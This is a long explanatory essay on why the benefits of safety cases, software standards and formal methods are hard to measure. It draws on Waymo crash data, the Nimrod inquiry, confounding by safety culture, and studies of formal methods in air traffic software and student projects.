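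As the number of flights n grows, the second part shrinks towards zero, but the total never falls below p, the probability that the program is fault-free. A program with a 99% chance of being fault-free therefore has at least a 99% chance of never failing, however many flights the aircraft type makes. A program that certainly has a fault but fails only once in a million flights has an e^(−100) chance of surviving 100 million flights, which is effectively zero. This difference matters in practice because the Airbus A320 family had already made more than 62 million flights when the paper appeared.

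Certifiers also want some protection in case the software does have a fault, and this has to come from experience. Rushby and colleagues assume the worst possible value of q and find that if p is above 0.9, the chance of completing n flights safely is well above p as long as the aircraft has already completed more than a tenth of them safely. About 1,000 test flights would therefore support a total of 10,000. An aircraft type makes far more flights than that in its lifetime, but 10,000 may cover the first few months, when only a few aircraft are in service. Those flights then count as evidence for the next period, when the fleet is larger. Rushby and colleagues call this "bootstrapping". Getting from 1,000 flights to 100 million takes five tenfold steps.

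This is a good account of how a cautious certifier could approve an aircraft without a test lasting 340,000 years, although it means that passengers on the early flights are helping to test the software. As evidence that standards work, it has a large gap, because the value of p needs its own evidence. A certifier who says that software built to DO-178C has a 99% chance of being fault-free is already assuming that the standard is very effective. Researchers would need about 300 comparable programs, all fault-free, to support that figure with 95% confidence from the record alone. Each program would also have to run long enough for even the rarest faults to appear. The value of p also has to cover faults in the requirements, which DO-178C largely leaves to other processes.

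Rushby and colleagues proposed two tests of their theory. In the first, researchers would ask certifiers to imagine 100 systems that had met a particular group of DO-178C objectives, such as the seven that deal with the software's detailed requirements. The certifiers would estimate how many of the 100 would ever fail because those requirements were wrong. Researchers would also count how many real systems of this kind had been in use without such a failure. They would combine the answers into a value of p for the whole standard and calculate whether confidence could grow as fast as a typical fleet. In the second test, researchers would show certifiers the completed model and ask whether it matched the way they think.

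The paper is a short proposal with no results, and it is unclear whether anyone has carried out either test. Apart from the count of real systems, both tests would mainly show what certifiers believe. The count would be hard to interpret because a system with no recorded failure may be fault-free or may not have run long enough to fail. The authors acknowledge that both ways of estimating p have weaknesses.

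Engineers also disagree about whether to use probabilities for design faults. Littlewood and Strigini report that some practitioners they respect consider such numbers a waste of resources and a temptation to self-delusion. Others have defended the older aviation standard, DO-178B, which didn't require proof of a failure rate as low as one in a billion hours, on the grounds that such proof is impossible. Littlewood and Strigini reply that anyone who prefers one set of practices to another is already claiming that it makes accidents less frequent, which is a claim about probability. They also regret that engineers spent 20 years using new methods without recording how well the methods worked. For example, nobody collected data on how often a property that engineers had "proved" of a program later turned out to be false.

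### What driverless cars have made countable

Road vehicles are an exception to much of this, because they crash often and cover long distances. In 2016, Nidhi Kalra and Susan Paddock of the RAND Corporation calculated how far driverless cars would have to travel to show that they were safe. American roads then had about 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. By the same 3/T rule, a fleet would have to drive about 275 million miles without a death to show with 95% confidence that its death rate was no higher. That would take 100 cars, driving day and night at 25 miles an hour, about 12 and a half years. At the time, this seemed a strong reason to think that road testing could never show whether the cars were safe before they went on sale.

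By the end of June 2026, Waymo had driven 271.3 million miles with no human driver. The company publishes its crashes alongside an estimate of how many human drivers would have had over the same distance in the same areas. The approximate counts below follow from its published differences and percentages:

| Type of crash | Expected from human drivers | Waymo |
|---|---|---|
| Someone reports an injury | 1,024 | 183 |
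| An airbag inflates in any vehicle | 437 | 80 |
| Someone is seriously injured or killed | 58 | 3 |

All three differences are far too large to be due to chance. The comparison also needs fewer crashes than the offshore study did, because human drivers cover so many miles that their crash rate is known almost exactly. This removes the 1/A term from the earlier calculation, so an expected 33 crashes at the human rate are enough to detect a halving, compared with 49 when both groups are small. Larger reductions need even fewer crashes to detect, and Waymo's are between 82% and 95%.

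More driving has also settled some comparisons of specific crash types. In the roughly 50 million miles that Teoh and colleagues studied, Waymo had three crashes with cyclists, so its rate could have been anywhere from about 60% lower than the human rate to more than three times as high. In the newer data, Waymo has nine cyclist crashes with injuries, compared with an expected 65. But its cars were in nine head-on crashes in which an airbag inflated, compared with an expected 13, and this difference could easily be chance.

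Deaths are still too rare to show a difference. Teoh and colleagues found no fatal crashes involving Waymo's driverless cars, but at the human rate they would have expected only about one in 50 million miles, and human drivers would have had a one-in-three chance of having none. In 271 million miles, the expected number rises to about six. If Waymo's true rate were half the human one, it would take about 1.5 billion miles to show it reliably. A reduction as large as the one for serious injuries would take far fewer miles to show. However, Waymo puts deaths and serious injuries into one category, so its headline figures don't show how many people died, and its mileage can't be compared directly with Kalra and Paddock's 275 million miles without a death.

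The figures for injuries have weaknesses too. Waymo relies on police reports to identify serious injuries and marks a crash as "unknown" if it can't get the report in time, so some recent serious injuries may be missing. About half of the Waymo cars in the crashes that Teoh and colleagues counted had nobody inside, which leaves fewer people to injure. On the other hand, police records miss some crashes by human drivers, and Waymo corrects for this only in its figures for injuries of any severity. The independent study used a different method and also found a large reduction, although it had to rely on Waymo for the mileage. Other companies publish little or no mileage. Cruise, which stopped driverless operation in 2023, had 41 crashes serious enough to count, but nobody can calculate a crash rate without the mileage.

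These are some of the best accident data available for any new safety-critical technology. They measure how safely Waymo's cars drive where they operate, but not how much the company's safety case contributed. Waymo similarly says that it uses its safety framework and safety case to decide, before release, whether a version of its software is safe enough, and that the crash data help to check that process afterwards. A poor record would have been a reason to doubt the safety case, but a good record could come from good sensors, cautious driving software or a careful choice of streets, even if the safety case changed nothing.

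More driving won't separate these explanations, because every mile comes from the same company with the same approach to safety. Comparing Waymo's cars with human drivers, who have no safety cases, doesn't help either, because the two differ in almost every other way as well. A study of safety cases depends on how many developers used one and how many did not, and Waymo's 271 million miles cover one developer that did.

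## Why no one can see what a project would have done without the method

When an assurance method prevents an accident, there is no accident to record. Take the airliner whose engineers noticed the danger of a brake fire while writing the safety case and fitted temperature sensors. If no brake ever catches fire, the sensors may have saved lives. But perhaps no brake would have caught fire anyway, or a mechanic would have noticed a scorched wheel during testing and the company would have fitted the same sensors a few months later. The company's files may show who found the problem and when, but not what would have happened without the safety case.

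Even a valuable fix will usually make no visible difference. Suppose an offshore platform has a flaw that would cause a major accident once in 1,000 years on average, and the safety case team removes it. Over 30 years of operation, the platform would have had a 97% chance of avoiding that accident even with the flaw. The fix was worth making, because a 3% chance of another Piper Alpha is far too high, but the operator should expect no such accident with or without it.

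People still treat a clean accident record as proof that a method works. In *Moving From SMS to Safety Case*, Zotov (2021) cites the end of major accidents in the North Sea after safety cases were introduced as evidence that they are effective. Peter Wilkinson, who regulated North Sea platforms in the 1990s and helped develop the safety case regime there, is more careful. He accepts in *Wilkinson Review of Leveson Paper* that it is difficult to prove that a safety case prevented an accident.

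Evaluators could compare a project that has a safety case with an identical one that doesn't, but large systems are rarely identical. Wilkinson points out that even production platforms that look alike are typically unique in their design and equipment. A company with enough money could build a second platform for the comparison, but it would have to choose who designs it. The original engineers can't forget what they learned from writing the safety case, and a new team might do better or worse for reasons unrelated to the method.

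### What a safety case adds to a review

Researchers can learn a little more from a single project by comparing the flaws that different teams find. Suppose the team writing a safety case for a railway signalling system finds 12 design flaws. A separate team reviews the same design without seeing the safety case and finds 10. Eight flaws are on both lists.

The safety case team could truthfully report that it found 12 flaws. But the review alone would have found eight of them, so the safety case added only four. The review also found two flaws that the safety case team missed, so the teams found 14 different flaws in total.

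The figure of four depends on what else the project would have done. If testers would later have caught three of those flaws, the safety case added only one. But some of the eight shared flaws may have been much cheaper to fix because the safety case team found them before anyone had settled the design. The flaws also differ in importance. Finding four spelling mistakes in an operating manual is worth less than finding one signal that can show green when the track is occupied.

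The overlap between the lists also gives an estimate of how many flaws both teams missed. Biologists use the same method, called capture-recapture, to count fish in a lake. They catch some fish, mark them, put them back and see how many marked fish turn up in a second catch. Here the flaws on the safety case team's list are the marked fish. The reviewers found 8 of those 12, or two-thirds. If they also found two-thirds of all the flaws in the design, their 10 flaws imply a total of 15:

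estimated total = (12 × 10) / 8 = 15

Since the teams found 14 between them, about one flaw remains.

This works only if a flaw that one team finds is no more likely than any other to be found by the other team. In practice some flaws are obvious to everyone and some are hard for anyone to see, perhaps because both teams trained in the same way or because neither has ever maintained a signalling system. Suppose the design really has 30 flaws, of which 10 are obvious and 20 are subtle. The safety case team finds 90% of the obvious flaws and 15% of the subtle ones, while the reviewers find 80% and 10%. On average, the results would be:

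| Kind of flaw | Actual number | Found by safety case team | Found by reviewers | Found by both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Obvious | 10 | 9 | 8 | 7.2 |
| Subtle | 20 | 3 | 2 | 0.3 |
| Total | 30 | 12 | 10 | 7.5 |

These counts are almost the same as before, and the formula gives almost the same answer: 12 × 10 / 7.5 = 16. But more than 15 flaws remain, rather than the one or two the formula implies. A manager who saw only the lists could not tell the two situations apart. If the teams had looked for different things, with one studying the trackside equipment and the other the software, the lists would hardly overlap, and the formula would greatly overestimate the number of hidden flaws.

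Most real projects don't allow even this much, because reviewers normally read the safety case before they start. They then confirm flaws that they might never have found alone. This increases the overlap between the two sets of findings, which lowers the estimate of remaining flaws and makes the safety case seem to have added less than it did. To avoid this, a company would have to withhold the safety case from its reviewers for a while, which is difficult if their job is to review it.

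### What else the effort could have bought

Suppose the signalling company spent 2,000 hours of engineers' time on its safety case and found four flaws that the review had missed. If another 2,000 hours of testing would have found three such flaws, the safety case was a slightly better use of the time. If testing would have found six, which is possible if the design has 30 flaws, the safety case left two more flaws in the design than testing would have. The safety case team could still correctly say that it had found four flaws the review had missed.

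Researchers usually start by assuming that a treatment has no effect, then ask whether the data are strong enough to reject that assumption. Habli and colleagues argue that the assumption is unrealistic for safety cases. Writing a safety case takes money and time, so it almost certainly changes the project in some way, unless the work is so isolated that the developers never see it. At worst, they suggest, it does some harm and no good. Rejecting "no effect" would therefore only confirm what engineers already knew, and wouldn't show that the change was for the better.

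Some researchers would rather ask whether safety cases are better than the alternatives and, if so, where, when and how. They would set out rival explanations of what safety cases do, including some unflattering ones, and look for observations that favour one over another. One rival explanation is that engineers would do more good by putting the effort into writing and following detailed standards for their own industry. Success stories from big projects don't help much in choosing between these explanations. Habli and colleagues describe published accounts of such projects as little more than detailed anecdotes.

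The alternative to a safety case isn't always more safety work, though. If the company would have spent the 2,000 hours on a new feature, comparing the safety case with extra testing makes the safety case look worse than it was. An engineer with a fixed safety budget and a regulator who can force a company to spend more may reasonably use different comparisons. In either case, the company keeps no record of the tests it decided not to run.

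A method can also use up attention. Nancy Leveson, a professor of aerospace engineering at MIT, warned of this in testimony on offshore drilling that appears in the MIT Energy Initiative's *Risk management in the oil and gas industry*. She described a "paperwork culture" in which employees spend their time writing elaborate arguments that a system is safe and very little time making it safe. Her example was the Nimrod aircraft.

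### What the Nimrod inquiry showed

Accident inquiries seem to avoid these difficulties, because investigators can start from a known disaster and ask what would have prevented it. Investigators can also question witnesses and read internal documents that outside researchers rarely see.

On 2 September 2006, Nimrod XV230 caught fire over Afghanistan after refuelling in mid-air, and all 14 people on board died. Fuel had leaked onto a pipe heated to about 400 degrees. The fire started in a part of the lower fuselage that the crew couldn't reach and that had no automatic fire suppression. Haddon-Cave (2017) writes in *Zen and the Art of Safety Case Maintenance in the Post-Nimrod World* that poor design and modifications since the 1960s had created the danger, and that a series of fuel leaks in the 1970s and 1980s had alarmed nobody.

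BAE Systems, the manufacturer, carried out the first two phases of the Nimrod's safety case, and a Ministry of Defence team carried out the third. According to Parallel Project Training's *Haddon Cave Report Into The Loss Of RAF Nimrod Xv230*, QinetiQ, a defence technology company, was the independent adviser. The work took nearly four years and cost more than £400,000. Haddon-Cave found that nobody at RAF Kinloss, where the Nimrods were based, had helped write the case, and that very few people there knew it existed.

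Two-fifths of the hazards, including the one that destroyed XV230, were still marked "open" when the ministry accepted the safety case as complete. A researcher who measured the safety case by the number of hazards identified would have counted listing that hazard as a success.

Haddon-Cave's report, *The Nimrod Review* (2009), proves that an aircraft can have a completed safety case and still be dangerous, and shows in detail how this can happen. *Normalisation of Deviance*, in the London Review of Books, quotes the report as saying that many of those involved assumed the Nimrod was "safe anyway" because it had flown successfully for 30 years. People make the same mistake when they treat a clean record as proof that a method works.

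It is much harder to learn from the report what safety cases contribute. Haddon-Cave concludes that a properly prepared safety case would have saved the aircraft, but this compares a bad safety case with a good one, not with having none. Without a safety case, the hot pipe and the leaking fuel would still have been there, and no one had dealt with them despite decades of leaks. The Nimrod would probably have crashed anyway, unless the ministry had spent the money on something else that revealed the danger, or people had been more watchful without a finished case to reassure them. Haddon-Cave thinks that military safety cases did lull people into a false sense of security.

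Other work might also have saved the aircraft. Chapter 13 of the Review criticises managers for the safety case, but also for failing to monitor trends in fuel leaks or to analyse earlier failures of the hot-air ducts. It notes that resources were shrinking at the time while demands on the fleet grew. Haddon-Cave lists seven factors that combined to cause the loss. If removing any one of them would have prevented it, supporters of seven reforms could each claim that theirs would have saved the same 14 lives. All seven claims could be true, and a ministry with £400,000 to spend would still not know which reform to choose.

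### The aircraft that did not crash

The larger problem is that an inquiry starts with a crash. To find out whether bad safety cases make crashes more likely, someone would have to compare the safety cases of aircraft that crashed with those of aircraft that flew safely.

Suppose 100 types of aircraft each have a safety case, five types suffer a fatal crash, and investigators find that four of those five had bad safety cases. If 80 of the 100 types had bad safety cases, the crash rate was 5% among them (4 of 80) and also 5% among the rest (1 of 20), so the quality of the case made no difference. If only 20 types had bad safety cases, the rates were 20% (4 of 20) and 1.25% (1 of 80), a sixteenfold difference. The five inquiries would report the same findings in both situations, because they don't cover the 95 types that didn't crash.

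Haddon-Cave's own criticisms suggest that bad safety cases were common. He lists a dozen faults he saw in military safety cases generally, including great length, obscure language, equal treatment of trivial and catastrophic hazards, and authors who might never have seen the aircraft they were writing about. If he is right, many aircraft with poor safety cases did not crash, and finding that the Nimrod had a poor one is less surprising than it first seems. This doesn't show that the faults are harmless, because most aircraft with a serious flaw don't crash either.

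Investigators also know the outcome. Haddon-Cave's team knew which hazard had killed the Nimrod's crew and could ask why nobody had dealt with it. The people who wrote the safety case had a long list of hazards and didn't know which one would matter. Reviewers who read safety cases from crashed and surviving aircraft, without knowing which were which, might find it harder to pick out the Nimrod's, although its many open hazards would be a strong clue.

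### Bad method or bad execution

In *The Use of Safety Cases in Certification and Regulation* (2011), Leveson argued against bringing a safety case regime to the United States, with the Nimrod as one of her main examples. She repeated her reasoning in *NYTimes: The Next Accident Awaits* (2014), a discussion on a mailing list for safety engineers. She argued that people who have to show a system is safe tend to look for evidence that it is, which psychologists call confirmation bias, and that reviewers tend to do the same. She added that most of the published safety cases she had seen were incorrect. On this view, the method can be expected to produce safety cases like the Nimrod's.

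Wilkinson replied that she had relied too heavily on a "seriously flawed" example and had said too little about the regulator. He agrees that confirmation bias is a danger, which he says is why the British and Australian offshore regimes put so much weight on rigorous challenge from the regulator. In his view, experienced practitioners already understood most of her criticisms and had acted on them. He helped to build both regimes, so he has an interest in defending them, but he is right that a regulator who writes prescriptive rules is in effect telling companies they will be safe if they follow them, which is just as hard to prove.

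Leveson argues that people who follow a required process are not subject to confirmation bias in the same way. Peter Ladkin, a computer scientist at the University of Bielefeld, asked in reply why the engineers who certify civil aircraft didn't suffer badly from it. The Nimrod can't settle this question. The belief that the aircraft was "safe anyway" came from its 30 years of flying, so it existed before the safety case did. An engineer with that belief could have filled in a prescriptive checklist just as carelessly, but a checklist with a line about fuel near hot pipes might also have forced someone to look.

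Part of the disagreement is about which effect to measure. Suppose a drug works well if patients take it four times a day, but half of them forget. A patient who never forgets should judge the drug by how well it works when taken properly, but a health service deciding whether to prescribe it to everyone has to count the patients who forget. Similarly, an engineer who has to write a safety case may want to know what a good one achieves, while a government deciding whether to require safety cases has to count the bad ones too. Wilkinson's reply is a good answer to the engineer, but to satisfy the government he would also have to show that regulators catch most of the bad safety cases.

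If people decide what counts as good execution only after a crash, they can also blame any failure on a badly written safety case, and no accident could ever count against the method. There had been some warning before the Nimrod crash. Lord Cullen's inquiry into the Ladbroke Grove rail crash, which reported in 2001, heard that railway safety cases were bureaucratic, relied too much on outside consultants and aimed mainly at compliance. Haddon-Cave acknowledges that many of his criticisms were not new. This makes the Nimrod harder to dismiss as a one-off, although both sets of criticisms came from inquiries into disasters and neither shows how common the faults were.

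Hawkins notes that Leveson's criticisms echo Haddon-Cave's, yet the two reached opposite conclusions. Haddon-Cave called safety cases "invaluable" when properly used, and recommended that the ministry keep them but make them shorter, write them in-house and give front-line crews and mechanics a major role. He also wanted to rename them "risk cases", so that nobody would start by assuming the aircraft was safe. The ministry kept the method, and its manual for military aircraft, *MASSC Issue 3*, has a chapter on common pitfalls that uses the Nimrod as an example. The advice is sensible, but finding out whether it prevents accidents would require comparing aircraft whose safety cases follow it with aircraft whose safety cases don't.

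## Why firms that adopt a method differ from those that do not

Even if researchers could compare aircraft whose safety cases follow the ministry's advice with those whose safety cases don't, the two groups would probably differ in other ways. People who take advice on safety cases may also inspect their equipment more often and listen when a mechanic reports a leak. If so, they would have fewer accidents even if the advice were useless.

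Suppose 100 firms run similar chemical plants. Fifty are careful and average one major accident each per 1,000 years of operation. The other fifty are careless and average four. Forty of the careful firms but only ten of the careless ones adopt a new assurance method, which has no effect on their accident rates.

| | Careful firms | Careless firms | Accidents per 1,000 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adopters | 40 | 10 | 1.6 |
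| Non-adopters | 10 | 40 | 3.4 |

The adopters' rate is (40 × 1 + 10 × 4)/50 = 1.6, and the non-adopters' rate is (10 × 1 + 40 × 4)/50 = 3.4. A researcher who knew only which firms had adopted the method and how many accidents each firm had would conclude that it cut accidents by 53%. More data would make the researcher more confident in this estimate but would not correct it.

An insurer could still use this figure to justify charging adopters less, because adopting the method is a sign that a firm is careful. A government that made the method compulsory would expect the other 50 firms to improve from 3.4 accidents to 1.6, but the average across all 100 firms would stay at 2.5.

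Selection can also make a good method look bad. A firm may adopt a method because its plant is unusually dangerous or because it has just had an accident, much as doctors give the strongest drugs to the sickest patients. Researchers therefore can't assume the real effect is smaller than the apparent one.

### Measuring safety culture

The usual remedy is to compare adopters with non-adopters that are equally careful. This works perfectly in the example, because equally careful firms have the same accident rate whether or not they adopt the method. But it is hard to find out which firms are careful. Researchers mostly use questionnaires that ask employees how they see their firm's safety policies, procedures and practices. They call the employees' shared view the firm's "safety climate" and often treat it as a measure of its safety culture.

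Suppose a questionnaire correctly classifies four out of five firms as careful or careless. Among firms rated careful, adopters have 1.2 accidents per 1,000 years and non-adopters have 2.5. Among firms rated careless, the figures are 2.5 and 3.8. After adjustment for these ratings, the useless method still appears to cut accidents by 42%. If the questionnaire classified nine out of ten firms correctly, the apparent cut would still be 29%.

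*Determinants of Safety Climate in Industrial Settings* (da Silva, Bornia and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 27 studies, whose questionnaires had from 7 to 81 questions and covered from 3 to 11 aspects of safety. It rated the validation of the questionnaire as "inadequate" in 20 of the 27. Some older questionnaires did badly only because their developers had not reported checks that later became standard. A bigger problem for anyone who wants to adjust for culture is that few of the studies tested whether the scores predicted safety outcomes.

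Beus, Payne and colleagues (2010), in *Safety Climate and Injuries*, combined the results of studies that measured safety climate first and injuries later. Across groups of workers, the correlation between the two was −0.24, on a scale where 0 means no relationship and −1 a perfect negative one. Climate scores accounted for about 6% of the variation in injuries (0.24 squared). The correlation also seemed to differ between workplaces, with a plausible range from −0.65 to +0.18, so in some workplaces better scores may go with more injuries. It was weaker in studies that counted injuries over a longer period, which is a problem for research on accidents that happen once in decades.

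Part of this weakness is due to chance. Injuries are rare enough that even a perfect measure of culture would predict them poorly in a small group, so nobody can tell from the correlation how much of a firm's culture the questionnaire has missed. The injuries in these studies ranged from slips and trips to those that kept people off work. Employees may be right that their managers care about handrails but not know about a corroded pipe that could blow up the plant.

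Past injuries predicted safety climate scores (a correlation of −0.29) slightly better than the scores predicted future injuries. This makes sense if people who have seen a colleague get hurt think less of their firm's safety practices. A survey carried out after an accident therefore partly reflects the accident, and researchers who adjust for its scores are partly adjusting for the accidents they want to explain. Some questionnaires make this worse by asking how dangerous the job is. Beus and colleagues point out that offshore drilling is risky whatever the safety climate on the platform.

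*How is safety climate formed?* (He and colleagues, 2019) takes a more favourable view of the same evidence, calling safety climate a "robust predictor" of safety outcomes and citing Beus and colleagues, among others. Of the parts of safety climate, Beus and colleagues found the most consistent relationship for whether employees think management is committed to safety, which had a correlation of −0.30 with later injuries. A manager looking for early signs of trouble could reasonably use a weak but consistent predictor, whereas researchers need to measure a confounder almost perfectly to remove it.

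There is also some doubt about what the questionnaires measure. Rae, Provan and Aboelssaad (2020), in *A manifesto for Reality-based Safety Science*, complain that researchers took almost three decades to start seriously questioning them. The problems they list include confusing safety climate with job satisfaction, and averaging individuals' opinions and treating the result as a property of the organisation.

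### When the method changes the culture

Better questionnaires wouldn't solve everything, because an assurance method may itself change a firm's culture. Culture can come before the method or after it:

- As a confounder: method adopted ← careful culture → fewer accidents
- As a mediator, a step through which the method works: method adopted → careful culture → fewer accidents

Researchers should adjust for safety culture when it influenced which firms adopted the method, but not when the method changed the culture. Suppose 100 firms all start out careless and average 4 accidents per 1,000 years. Fifty adopt the method, which makes 25 of them careful and lowers the average for those 25 to 1. The adopters as a group now average 2.5, so the method has prevented more than a third of their accidents. If researchers then compare only firms with the same culture, they find that careless adopters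 and careless non-adopters both average 4. The 25 careful firms drop out because there are no careful non-adopters to compare them with, and the researchers wrongly conclude that the method has no effect.

Safety culture is probably both a cause and an effect of adopting a method. A careful firm is more likely to adopt a safety case, and writing it may make the firm more careful still. Researchers can partly separate the two by measuring culture before any firm adopts the method, but it is too late to do this for methods that whole industries took up decades ago. Later surveys can't reliably fill the gap. *Exploratory analysis of the safety climate and safety behavior relationship* surveyed factory workers at the start of a safety programme and again a year later, and found that changes in safety climate scores did not necessarily match changes in how safely people behaved.

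### When everyone has to adopt

A regulator can stop firms from choosing whether to adopt a method by making it compulsory, but this also removes the comparison group unless the rule takes effect at different times for different firms. All British offshore operators have needed safety cases since the 1990s, so researchers have no similar British platforms without them for comparison. They can compare safety before and after the rules changed, but the Piper Alpha disaster, which led to the new rules, may also have frightened operators into making voluntary improvements. They can also compare Britain with other countries, but those have different regulators, equipment and seas.

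Researchers could also compare firms that carry out the compulsory method well with firms that carry it out badly, but the two groups may again differ in how careful they are. Suppose 40 of the 50 careful firms write good safety cases, only 10 of the 50 careless ones do, and a careless firm has four times as many accidents as a careful one. Firms with good safety cases will then have 53% fewer accidents than the rest, even if nobody acts on the safety cases.

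One proposal at the NASA researchers' 2014 workshop was to find out whether standards such as DO-178C work better at their higher levels. But a company may well put its best engineers on the software that could crash the aircraft. If that software had fewer faults, the reason might be the engineers rather than the standard.

Developers who use the alternative methods that DO-178C allows are no better as a comparison group, because a company that can persuade a certifier to accept an unusual method is unlikely to be typical.

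### Aviation's good record

Supporters of prescriptive standards often cite airliners as evidence that the standards work, since airliner makers follow demanding software standards and accident rates are very low. Rushby reported in *New Challenges In Certification For Aircraft Software* (2011) that nobody had ascribed a crash in passenger service to a software error. In 2018 and 2019, two Boeing 737 MAX airliners crashed, killing 346 people, after flight-control software acting on a faulty sensor reading repeatedly pushed their noses down. The software did what its designers had specified, so the crashes are better evidence about the wider safety process than about standards for correct code. Even including these crashes, airliners have a very good safety record.

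Rushby takes the record as a sign that DO-178B, the version of the standard then in use, was effective, but he gives several other reasons why aircraft might be safe. The industry investigates its accidents thoroughly and learns from them. Airliners are fundamentally similar, and new generations arrive only every 10 or 20 years, which leaves time to update standards. Few companies develop aircraft systems, and most have long experience and a strong safety culture. Boeing and Airbus also work closely with their suppliers, so problems between systems are less likely to go unnoticed.

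Some of the improvement came from new equipment. Pilots who had lost track of their position used to fly sound aircraft into mountains or the ground, and these crashes caused half of all aviation deaths. A system that warns pilots about the terrain ahead has largely ended these crashes. The system depends on software, so the standard may have helped make it trustworthy, but the system had to be invented before the standard could help.

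Graydon and Holloway are unconvinced by the argument that aviation's safety record shows its standard works. The developers' care could explain both why they comply with the standard and why their aircraft are safe. No one has measured the correlation between compliance and safety, which would be difficult because the standard has gone through several versions and some assessors are said to be more lenient than others. A standard that worked for older aircraft also might not work as well for new ones with more complex and autonomous software.

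Several people at the workshop believed that the best teams would build safe software without a standard. If so, DO-178C does as little for them as the useless method did for the careful firms. But the first version came out in 1982, so many of today's best engineers have worked under the standard for their whole careers and may have learned their good habits from it. In that case, their software might stay safe for years after the standard was abolished, until they retired and people who had never used it took over. The accident record can't show which explanation is right, because the established aircraft makers have had both the standard and the good habits for decades.

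### An air traffic system designed in two ways

Researchers can try to avoid differences between firms by comparing two methods within one project. *Investigating the influence of formal methods* (Pfleeger and Hatton, 1997) did this for CDIS, an information system for air traffic controllers in London. According to Hall, its chief designer, CDIS had nearly 100 computers and about 200,000 lines of code. Praxis, the company that built it, designed some parts informally and others using formal methods, which describe software in mathematical notation.

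Praxis gave the researchers its records of faults and fixes, and they analysed about 3,000 fault reports from before delivery, as well as later changes up to June 1994. Finney (1998), in *The Application of Software Metrics to the area of Formal Specification*, sets out the results:

| | Formal design | Informal design |
|---|---|---|
| Changes due to faults before delivery, per 1,000 lines | 19.6 | 21.0 |
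| Faults found when testing individual modules, per module | 0.46 | 0.70 |
| Changes after delivery, per 1,000 lines | 0.58 | 1.61 |

The last row shows 64% fewer later changes in the formally designed parts, but the difference may not be due to formal design. Praxis had concentrated formal design on the critical modules and given those to its best developers. It had designed the user interface informally, and people notice faults on a screen sooner than faults deep in a program. Before delivery, the number of changes per 1,000 lines in the formal parts ranged from 9.1 to 25.2 depending on the notation, and the parts that used the most common notation needed more changes than the informal ones.

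The informally designed parts weren't a clean comparison group either, because Praxis had written a largely formal specification for the whole system before it designed any of the parts. The code was unusually simple in both the formally and informally designed parts, and the researchers thought the formal specification was probably the reason. If they were right, both groups shared much of the benefit of formal methods, and comparing them would not measure that benefit.

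Pfleeger and Hatton found no compelling evidence that formal design alone had produced better code, but they concluded that formal design combined with other techniques had produced highly reliable code. The system had also been tested very thoroughly, partly because the contract required tests to run every statement in the program. Pfleeger and Hatton complain that people tend to think about evaluation only after they have used a technology. In this case, it was then too late to give some of the critical modules to the weaker developers.

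In the mid-1990s, British Aerospace ran a comparison that it had planned in advance, with European funding. Two separate teams developed the same small device for controlling the flow of classified messages. Both used the company's normal process, and one added formal methods. In the first stage, the engineer using formal methods asked the customer about 60 questions, and the other engineer asked about 40. The extra questions uncovered a special case missing from the original requirements. The other engineer missed it, which had a large impact on the project later.

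Supporters of formal methods expect this kind of benefit. But each side had one engineer, so the comparison was also between two people, and the more inquisitive one may have happened to get the formal method. In the next stage, as Finney notes, the engineers on the two sides had different levels of experience, which casts doubt on most of the later comparisons.

### Students who chose the harder course

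In 2002, Ann Sobel and Michael Clarkson published a study of university students who had written programs, mostly in pairs, to simulate a set of lifts. Some of the students had volunteered for a curriculum that included formal methods, and the others had taken the ordinary courses. All six formal methods teams wrote programs that passed all six of the researchers' tests, compared with 5 of the 11 other teams. Sobel and Clarkson concluded that formal methods had made the programs more correct. They considered the two groups equally able because both had started with similar scores on the ACT, a college admissions test.

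The difference is unlikely to be luck. If 11 of the 17 teams would have passed whichever method they used, the chance that all six formal methods teams would be among them is only about 4%. But the cause could be better students rather than a better method. Berry and Tichy (2003), in *Comments on "Formal Methods Application"*, argued that the volunteers were probably more motivated, since they had signed up for extra courses and some of their classes met outside normal hours. The volunteers, who included Clarkson, had also had more teaching and knew they were taking part in a trial. They grew so close that they planned a reunion.

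In a later exam based on questions from a graduate admissions test, the formal methods students gave 36% more correct answers than the average final-year student in their subject. Sobel and Clarkson believed that formal methods had improved the students' problem-solving. Berry and Tichy thought such a large improvement unlikely and took the result as evidence that the volunteers had been more talented from the start. Analytical skill is a mediator in the first explanation and a confounder in the second. An analytical test just before the courses began would have helped to show which explanation was right, but the only earlier scores were from the much more general ACT.

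Berry and Tichy also objected that the researchers had measured the outcome with only six tests. That is very few for a task as intricate as scheduling lifts, even though the programs averaged only 129 lines, and different tests might have given a different result. The researchers hadn't recorded how long the teams worked or how the ordinary teams went about it. Some of those teams may have started coding without any design, in which case the study compared formal methods with no method.

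Sobel and Clarkson (2003), in *Response to "Comments on 'Formal methods application'"*, maintained that their experiment was valid. They said many of the supposed faults were misunderstandings and others were inherent in an educational experiment. Berry and Tichy had already accepted that a university couldn't force students to take the formal course, but the flaw leaves the same doubt about the result even if it was unavoidable. Berry and Tichy suggested teaching formal methods to everyone and then choosing at random, just before the task, which teams would use them.

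The evidence shows only that volunteers with extra training wrote programs that passed more of a small set of tests. A company hiring programmers might find that useful, because an interest in formal methods may be a good sign in an applicant. The result is much weaker evidence for making existing staff use them. Berry had earlier suggested that the reported successes of formal methods are due more to the kind of people who choose to use them than to the methods themselves. If he is right, a company that imposed them on reluctant programmers would see little of the improvement that the volunteers seemed to show.

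## Why researchers cannot see most safety cases

Berry and Tichy could criticize the lift experiment because Sobel and Clarkson had published how they ran it. Industrial projects seldom get that kind of scrutiny because companies keep most of their safety cases and defect records private.

The developer or operator of a system has the full safety case and the test results and analyses behind it. A regulator has a copy if the law requires the company to submit one. Consultants and independent assessors may have parts of it, usually under contracts that forbid them to share it. Defect records are even harder to get because they tend to stay inside the company that wrote the software, and a car or an aircraft contains software from many suppliers, each with its own records. Even people who work with a system every day may never see its safety case, and very few people at the Nimrod's home base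 knew that it had one.

### Why companies keep them private

A useful safety case explains how a system works and what happens when each part fails, which is much of what a competitor would like to know about the design. Defect records can reveal which ways of working produce good software. Graydon and Holloway suggest that companies may refuse to release such data for fear that competitors will copy their success.

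Another reason given for keeping safety cases confidential is the fear of legal claims. Suppose an airliner's safety case lists brake fires as a hazard and argues that the remaining risk is acceptable. If a brake later catches fire and injures someone, that person's lawyer can use the safety case to show that the manufacturer knew about the danger. A vaguer safety case would give the lawyer less evidence. Companies therefore have the most reason to hide the safety cases that are most explicit about what could go wrong, and researchers would probably learn the most from those.

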